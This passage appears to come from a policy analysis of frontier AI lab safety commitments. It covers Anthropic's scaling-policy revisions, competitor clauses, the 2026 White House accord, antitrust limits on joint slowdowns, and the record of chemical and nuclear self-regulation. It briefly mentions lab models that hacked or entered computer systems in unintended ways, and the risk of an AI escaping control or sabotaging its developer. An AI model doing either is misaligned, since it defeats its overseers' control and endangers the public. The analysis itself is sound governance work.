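Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. In version 3.1, the company added that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This states the company's intentions but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

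Version 3.2 strengthened the trust's role in outside review, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed that threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The damage now need only be comparable to COVID-19's, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must also be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes it harder.

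Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research twice. Under the February definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

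Anthropic said the second test would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. The company wanted to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, which it admitted was hard to define. This threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic's main promises about competitors apply.

Version 3.4 also narrowed who inside Anthropic sees a full Risk Report. The company had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. Fewer employees can now compare the full report with the public version, though Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction.

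### Candour or a broken promise

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the February revision and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options when the old rule became too burdensome to follow. It could pause and fall behind, keep the rule and invoke an exception to it, or drop the rule and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

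Changing a commitment openly can also make later reports more honest, because it eases the pressure Karnofsky had felt to conclude that models were below the thresholds. Anthropic can now call a model dangerous without triggering a pause, but it can also publish a frank warning and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubted that such a report would alarm governments as much as a pause would.

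Critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old one. Mowshowitz collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus before the Sirens. Hubinger later said he had only described where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move.

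Anthropic could point out that its policy had always allowed amendments and, since October 2024, had included an exception for cases where a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Karnofsky accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a firm promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz argued that the company had benefited from it, because people who worried about AI had trusted Anthropic more than they otherwise would. He thought admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but that Anthropic should still lose trust for it. Habryka considered the old rule unworkable and thought the company should answer for having published it.

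The timing supports the critics to some extent. Anthropic kept the promise while the safeguards were affordable, and withdrew it when its leaders could foresee a long and expensive pause. Karnofsky explains the same timing by saying that the higher requirements were impossible. One test of these explanations is whether Anthropic replaced the impossible duties with burdensome but feasible ones. Williams and Freund suggested two: a minimum level of staffing or spending on the roadmap's goals, and board approval before the release of models above a set capability. Anthropic adopted neither in February. It seems to have given up more than Karnofsky's argument required, although its promise to maintain its existing safeguards is still a real burden.

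Anthropic's later conduct complicates the criticism. Mowshowitz had expected the company to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for an extended and costly period. Anthropic has since paused some training and postponed its next model. It had no written duty to do either, so nobody could have held it to these delays, and it is debatable whether they were long and costly enough to prove him wrong.

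### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets a company relax or adapt its rule according to what rivals do. Such a clause can be a loophole, but in the two-lab game a promise that depends on what the rival does can work better than an unconditional one.

If A promises to be strict whatever happens, B gets 60 by going lax and 45 by being strict, so B goes lax. If A promises instead to copy whatever B does, B gets 45 by being strict and only 30 by going lax, so B has a reason to be strict. This works only if A can see what B is doing and B believes the promise, which B may doubt because A could still get 60 by going lax while B is strict.

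The labs' starting point also matters. If each lab changes its rules only when the other does, two labs that start strict will stay at 45 each, and two that start lax will stay at 30. Williams and Freund noticed this kind of shift in starting point in Anthropic's policy, which used to begin with demanding safeguards that the company might lower and now begins with more modest ones that it might raise.

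OpenAI added a clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer creates or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities but without comparable safeguards. The adjustment applies only to the relevant kind of risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

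| | Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or its rivals have strong safeguards |
| Effect | Safeguards may fall | Safeguards may fall but must stay stronger than the rival's | Safeguards must rise, with delays if necessary |
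| Duty to the public | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Announce the adjustment and share evidence that its safeguards are stronger | Discuss rivals in a Risk Report if their risks help justify going ahead |

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the new version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements under the same main conditions. One of these is that OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival. If every lab had this clause and obeyed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would need a rival whose safeguards were already weaker. But a single careless developer outside the arrangement could allow all the others to lower their safeguards nearly to its level.

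OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't require a separate public announcement when this factor influences the decision, so outsiders could find it hard to tell whether a rival's conduct had lowered the standard.

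Anthropic's current clauses cover three situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The leader in the racing model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their standard. In the third, one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a model.

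Both companies require good evidence before a clause takes effect, but with opposite results. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and needs proof before it can loosen them, so uncertainty about rivals favours strictness. Anthropic needs strong evidence before it must add delays, so uncertainty favours going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. The promise about matching all competitors does not take effect if even one competitor has poor safeguards, or safeguards that nobody can check.

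Karnofsky said he expected these commitments to do little good or harm, and saw them more as a signal of intentions than a solution to the coordination problem. He had resisted a firmer rule because it might have required Anthropic to pause merely for lack of information about its rivals. But under the racing model, publishing what each lab's models can do may itself intensify a race. Labs could reduce this danger by sharing evidence about safeguards while revealing less about capabilities, though the two are hard to separate when a safeguard exists to contain a particular capability.

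OpenAI's clause may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But its 1 September announcement that Astra had reached that level still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the update seems to be later than planned.

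### How much safety one strict lab buys

A lab that adopts strict rules alone reduces risk most when the danger comes from its own systems. If each lab's AI might escape control or sabotage its developer's work, a lab that prevents this removes its own share of the risk whatever the others do. In the two-lab game, one strict lab cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. With five similar labs, one strict lab would cut it from 50% to 40%, and the remaining risk would still threaten everyone, including the strict lab.

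Misuse is different because a criminal can choose the least protected model. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe in every month that an unprotected model with a dangerous ability is available. If the first lab to build such a model releases it without safeguards, the chance of catastrophe over the next two years is about 21%. If that lab protects its model perfectly but a rival releases an unprotected one six months later, the chance falls to about 17%. If the gap is only three months, it falls to about 19%.

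Amodei estimated leads of a few months between American labs and 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. These leads roughly limit how long one American lab's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of reach if the next developer to achieve it takes no precautions. If that developer does protect its model, the ability stays out of reach for longer.

A competitor's failure to adopt the same rules matters most when it catches up and releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them, and users can train away the model's refusals. Good security at a leading lab also loses some of its value, because people who would have stolen its model can download a comparable one.

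A strict lab may even help competitors narrow the gap. They can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and learn from the strict lab's published research. In October 2024, Anthropic removed from its basic security standard a commitment to guard against distillation. It said the models then under that standard had not reached dangerous thresholds, though it remained concerned about more capable ones. Even if a lab protects a dangerous ability well against direct misuse, building it first can help a less careful developer get it sooner.

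A lab can use the limits of acting alone as an excuse not to act. Suppose two labs both offer unprotected models with the same dangerous ability. Each can truthfully say that adding safeguards to its own model would achieve little, because criminals would switch to the other. If both added safeguards, the danger would fall sharply. Anthropic's rules require it to acknowledge the full risk of its models, even when they add little to the overall risk, which makes this excuse more visible. The company can still use the excuse if its board and trust agree.

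A lead is worth more if defenders use it to prepare. In the misuse example, suppose they spend the six months repairing software or improving checks on orders for dangerous biological materials, and this halves the monthly risk afterwards. The chance of catastrophe over two years then falls to about 9%, compared with 17% from the delay alone. OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers could help if the testers find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model.

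## Joint pledges and industry standards bodies

If every frontier lab adopts the same strict rule at once, none loses customers to a laxer rival. Both labs in the two-lab game would gain from such an agreement. But signing it doesn't change the payoffs, and each lab would still do better by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. So neither lab has much reason to comply with a pledge that nobody can check or enforce.

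A pledge can do more if the labs would like to be strict but doubt one another. When reporters, recruits and customers put pressure on a lone lax lab, each lab in the game had to be more than 75% sure that the other would be strict before it would be strict itself. If both chief executives signed a pledge at a ceremony, that confidence might rise from 50% to 80%, and both labs would then be strict even without a penalty. A pledge would not work on a lab that sees a rival's caution as an opportunity, as Karnofsky believed some do, though such a lab may sign anyway because it has almost nothing to lose by signing.

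### Why joint terms tend to be weak

Suppose five labs are negotiating a minimum period of safety testing before each release, and the longest periods they would accept are 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 weeks. If all five must sign, the pledge can require only one week. The four more willing labs could agree on four weeks on their own, but the fifth could then release its models up to four weeks sooner. If none of the four would accept a disadvantage of more than two weeks, they would settle for two. That is twice the minimum all five would have signed, but it leaves the fifth lab free to do no testing.

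Treaties sometimes avoid this problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The main AI pledges have had neither feature.

Negotiators can also get every company to sign by leaving the disputed point vague. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* gives an example from the White House commitments of 2023. Meta let people download and modify some of its most advanced models, which most of the other companies were more reluctant to do. The companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", which left each free to carry on as before. The Seoul pledge similarly handled disagreement about acceptable risk by letting each signatory set its own thresholds.

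### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed the same day, to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

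The accord is one page long, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly all of its terms. The accord first makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. Each signatory therefore answers only for itself and gains no right to inspect the others. The signatories then commit to what they call "four layers of controls and audits".

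The first layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, which labs' models had done several times that summer. The accord contains no capability threshold and no duty to stop. All six companies had already signed the Seoul pledge, in which they promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, so the accord commits them to less on this point.

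For the second layer, each company assigns an internal team to check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. The accord doesn't specify whom this team reports to or whether it can delay a release.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord is firmer here than the Seoul pledge, under which companies agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. But the auditor only has to check the controls against the company's own intentions. If a company intends a filter to block half of all dangerous requests, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write, but the accord includes no such rules for AI.

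The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. The accord does not require anyone to publish these reports. It also does not require companies to explain changes to their controls in public, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments had asked the Seoul signatories to do.

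The accord's last two clauses are looser. The companies will meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promise to carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*). He planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would watch over "the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police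 yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Anthropic and OpenAI probably needed to change the least to meet the accord, since both already had a board-level safety committee and had promised to admit embedded evaluators. The other signatories may have more to put in place, so the accord could still raise the lowest standard among the six even if it does little to raise the highest.

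### Who wrote the accord and who stayed out

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

The accord was reportedly Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the House Speaker. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft before the lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win over the other guests. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed Zuckerberg's role to Politico, and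 two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

Whoever writes the first draft can leave out anything their own company would refuse. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord puts no limit on releasing model weights, the issue on which Meta had differed most from the other labs. It also contains nothing about speed, although Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier and Musk, Altman and Hassabis had publicly agreed with him. After the lunch, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

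This is the expected result if the least willing signatory sets the terms, but there are other explanations. The administration opposed regulation and helped shape the text. The companies' lawyers may also have warned that a written agreement among rivals to slow down could be illegal. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step that "the whole industry could come to".

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul pledge, so they do not avoid joint pledges on principle. Both rent computing power to other AI developers and sell access to those developers' models, so a rule that bound them could reach well beyond their own models. The accord has no way to pressure a company that declines to join.

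### The December deadlines

The signatories had set no dates for any of this until early December, when they agreed on some after meeting the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What remains open |
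|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, its independence and its power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, when the audit must end and who may read it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How strict the controls must be and how soon they must work |
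| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How high the minimum is, since each company's standards are its own |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company has complied | What happens if the meeting does not take place or the committee finds a breach |

Anyone will soon be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap or named an auditor, which was not possible under the September text. But the dates are less demanding than they look. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for an auditor to check. The audits have no deadline, so the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. It is unclear whether the evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI count as auditors.

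The deadlines are voluntary too, but a company that falsely claimed to have met one might be breaking consumer-protection law. One of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

### The Cato and Brookings assessments

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He called it a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

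One argument for this approach is that self-regulation needs no vote in Congress and no new agency. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* made this argument on political grounds after California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have created a state division to write and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry fought the bill, and legislators changed it drastically. The article judged that a federal version looked impossible but that a self-regulatory model might win support from both parties. That judgement is now partly out of date because California and New York have passed laws on safety frameworks, though these laws let companies decide much of what the frameworks contain.

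Londoño does not support every voluntary scheme. In an earlier comment, which the Cato Institute distributed in *Cato's Londoño*, he criticised the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models because the government had not published it. The comment's headline was a prediction that the framework would not reassure anyone. Much the same criticism applies to audits under the accord if only the company and its directors read them.

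Writers at the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, doubt that the industry can regulate itself. Tom Wheeler, who once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, shortly before the accord, that labs must make their decisions in the public interest. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin in 2024, called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply equally to everyone. Without one, they expected some companies to cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argued that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress can change this. They wanted the rules to give a say to civil society,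 AI users and others affected by AI.

The two sides disagree mainly about what audits are for. If a lab's greatest danger is its own carelessness, such as a monitoring system that nobody has tested, an auditor who works for the company can do a lot of good, because the company wants to find the problem. Brookings is more worried about risks that a company understands and chooses to run because outsiders would bear most of the harm. None of the accord's four layers gives those outsiders a say. The company hires the auditor, and the board committee oversees both. Brookings has the better argument about that kind of risk, but the accord could well prevent accidents like the one that led to it.

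### A standards body for frontier AI

An industry body could supply the missing standard by writing one set of rules and judging every member against it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July 2026, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about creating one. They do not seem to have published its rules or said who would run it.

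Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share safety research and, under an agreement announced in 2025, information about threats and vulnerabilities. But the forum does not license models or fine its members, so calling a similar organisation a standards authority would change little.

FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires almost every American firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that dislikes the rules therefore cannot resign and keep trading for the public. FINRA can demand records, fine members and expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from members FINRA has punished. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

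Frontier AI would need a version of each of these powers. Compulsory membership is the hardest to create without a law. A lab that left a voluntary body would damage only its reputation, and Microsoft and Amazon have already shown that a large company can decline to sign. Governments could discourage labs from leaving by buying AI only from members, and insurers could do so by charging non-members more. These pressures would have little effect on a lab that sold mostly to consumers or gave its models away.

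The body would also need to see models before release, including versions that a lab uses only internally. It could employ its own testers or rely on embedded evaluators who reported to both it and the company. Anthropic's right to redact METR's findings suggests that labs would fight hard over this access. They would be sharing their most valuable secrets with an organisation that included their rivals, so its staff would have to keep each lab's secrets from the other members.

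To deter cheating, the expected penalty would have to exceed what a lab gained by it. In the earlier example, the gain from breaking a promise was about $1.7 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. If the body detected half of all breaches, its fines would have to exceed $3.4 billion, and few companies would voluntarily give a private organisation the power to impose those. An order to delay or withdraw a model would probably deter more, since it would take away what the lab had gained by cheating.

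If every member of a standards body had a veto, its rules would tend towards what the least willing member accepts. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this problem, but people who understand frontier models often work for the labs, used to work for them or depend on them for access. A body controlled by large labs could instead write rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for Google but might bankrupt a start-up.

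### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Competition law exists largely to stop companies from escaping a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms earn more if both charge high prices than if they undercut each other, but each gains by undercutting, which benefits customers. If the firms agree on prices instead, competition law treats them as a cartel. A pact among labs to slow down AI has the same structure. It might protect the public from a disaster, but it would also spare the labs the expense of competing, and a court could find it hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

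The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models might fall into either group, because it limits what they sell and how quickly their products improve. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. Although they allegedly delayed a safety improvement and AI companies would be delaying a danger, both cases involve rivals agreeing not to outdo one another.

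Safety is a weak defence for agreements between competitors under American antitrust law. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that judges could not excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself was harmful, and that an industry that wanted an exemption had to ask Congress.

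The White House's approval wouldn't protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices. The companies said that federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it, but the Court held that such approval gave no immunity. Trump's signature on the accord therefore doesn't legalise everything the six companies might do together. The promise to hire auditors is probably safe, because it doesn't limit any company's output. The regular meetings on standards are riskier if executives use them to discuss release dates or training plans.

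| What the labs do | Likely treatment in American law |
|---|---|
| Each lab pauses by its own decision after an accident | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Labs jointly ask Congress to require a waiting period | Generally protected as a petition to the government |
| Labs warn one another about a jailbreak or a security flaw | Usually lawful, but riskier if they also reveal business plans |
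| Labs help write test standards through a body with fair and open procedures | Usually lawful |
| Labs agree to delay training or releases by 60 days | Serious risk, because the agreement directly limits competition |
| Labs persuade chip or cloud suppliers to cut off a company that breaks the rules | Serious risk, because courts may treat it as a boycott |

The proposed standards body could face a boycott claim. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild that refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and called it an "extra-governmental agency". A private AI body with real power to punish its members might look uncomfortably similar. FINRA avoids most of this legal risk because Congress provided for it and a federal agency supervises it. An AI standards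 body would therefore need legislation most for the powers that would make it effective.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

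The subscribers have to show an agreement. Companies can legally watch and copy one another, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a conspiracy, not just similar behaviour. An essay followed within hours by three approving posts is weak evidence, since none of the posts named a date or a limit. Another explanation for the pauses in training is that OpenAI and Anthropic each had incidents to investigate.

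Anthropic's later delay is harder for the defendants to explain. Courts treat a company's costly action as some evidence of conspiracy if it would make sense only if rivals did the same. A lab that postpones a model for safety reasons, without an accident of its own to justify the delay, nearly fits this description. Amodei would presumably argue that Anthropic acted alone and had promised to do so whatever others did. Competition law therefore gives labs some reason to avoid conditional promises such as "we will slow down if you do", which were more effective in the two-lab game.

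The subscribers would also have to prove that the agreement harmed them, perhaps by giving them a worse product at the same price. That would be difficult, but the damages could be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months. They would lose $300 million in total, which American law would triple to $900 million. Each company in the conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. Even a weak case might lead a company's lawyers to advise its executives to stop talking to rivals about safety.

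### A waiver or guidance

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because they were talking about different steps. A lab can admit embedded evaluators, improve its security or delay a model without consulting anyone, but agreeing with its rivals on a common limit to the rate of progress, the second step in Amodei's plan, could violate antitrust law.

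The government has granted something like a narrow waiver before. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials had to approve the plans and supervise the meetings, and companies that followed the plans gained a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could cover, for example, limits on automated research and the exchange of test results, and exclude any discussion of prices, customers or wages.

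The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Exemptions warrant caution because companies can stretch them to cover ordinary collusion, and Congress seldom repeals them. Existing law permits much of what labs say they want to do, including sharing warnings and developing test standards, so clear guidance might be enough to reassure their lawyers.

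Guidance would help less with an agreement to slow down. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but its letter does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers. Only Congress can reliably protect the labs from those lawsuits. If Congress instead required every lab to wait 60 or 90 days before using a new model in AI research, as Amodei has proposed, the labs would not need an agreement, and the rule would also cover American companies that had refused to sign one.

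## What voluntary rules did in other industries

The frontier labs' pledges are a few years old, but several other industries have had voluntary rules for much longer. American nuclear operators and chemical companies wrote their own safety codes after disasters in 1979 and 1984. American stockbrokers have policed one another under a federal law since the 1930s, and European carmakers promised in 1998 to build cars that emitted less carbon dioxide. These rules changed companies' conduct much more in some industries than in others, and the carmakers' promise probably also delayed a law.

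### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of all chemical companies, because most Americans did not distinguish between them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The researcher Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that, like chemicals, the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

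The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most US chemicals, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered a company's procedures and staffing but set no limits on its pollution. For example, each company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, so it could in theory comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

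King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used a federal database of the toxic chemical emissions that American factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the industry.

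King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill of each would be, because the database includes both food colouring and phosgene, a gas that armies have used as a weapon. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A factory scored badly if it emitted more than this, and a company counted as improving if its factories became cleaner relative to similar ones.

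The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test used only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

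The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990 members kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. An industry can therefore truthfully report great progress under a voluntary code even if the code did little to change its members' conduct.

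King and Lenox thought polluting companies had joined Responsible Care to protect themselves. Membership made a careless company look careful, and after an accident the company could say it had followed accepted practice. Some researchers had expected informal pressures to prevent this. For example, chief executives might shame one another at meetings or learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Responsible Care had these pressures, but they were evidently too weak.

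The study measured only emissions, so members may have improved more in other ways, such as preventing accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

By 2002 the association had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping to bring about the reform. They could do that research only because a law required every large factory to publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined.

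### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own, since a plant could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) notes that the operators also wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

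The main account of what followed is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He drew on more than a hundred interviews and described appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement after it. The title refers to the operators' shared fate, since the public was unlikely to tolerate nuclear power at all after another serious accident, whoever caused it. The operators also shared the financial risk, because federal law requires each of them to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

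INPO regularly inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, looks for weaknesses and rates the plant. The plant's chief executive hears the results in person. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president also showed the chief executives every plant's score, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could ruin them.

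Operators had a financial reason to avoid a poor rating, as well as the embarrassment. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, their collective insurance company considers a plant's rating when it sets premiums. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then inspected the plants itself and ordered one of them to shut. The two bodies also both put pressure on the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management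 was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

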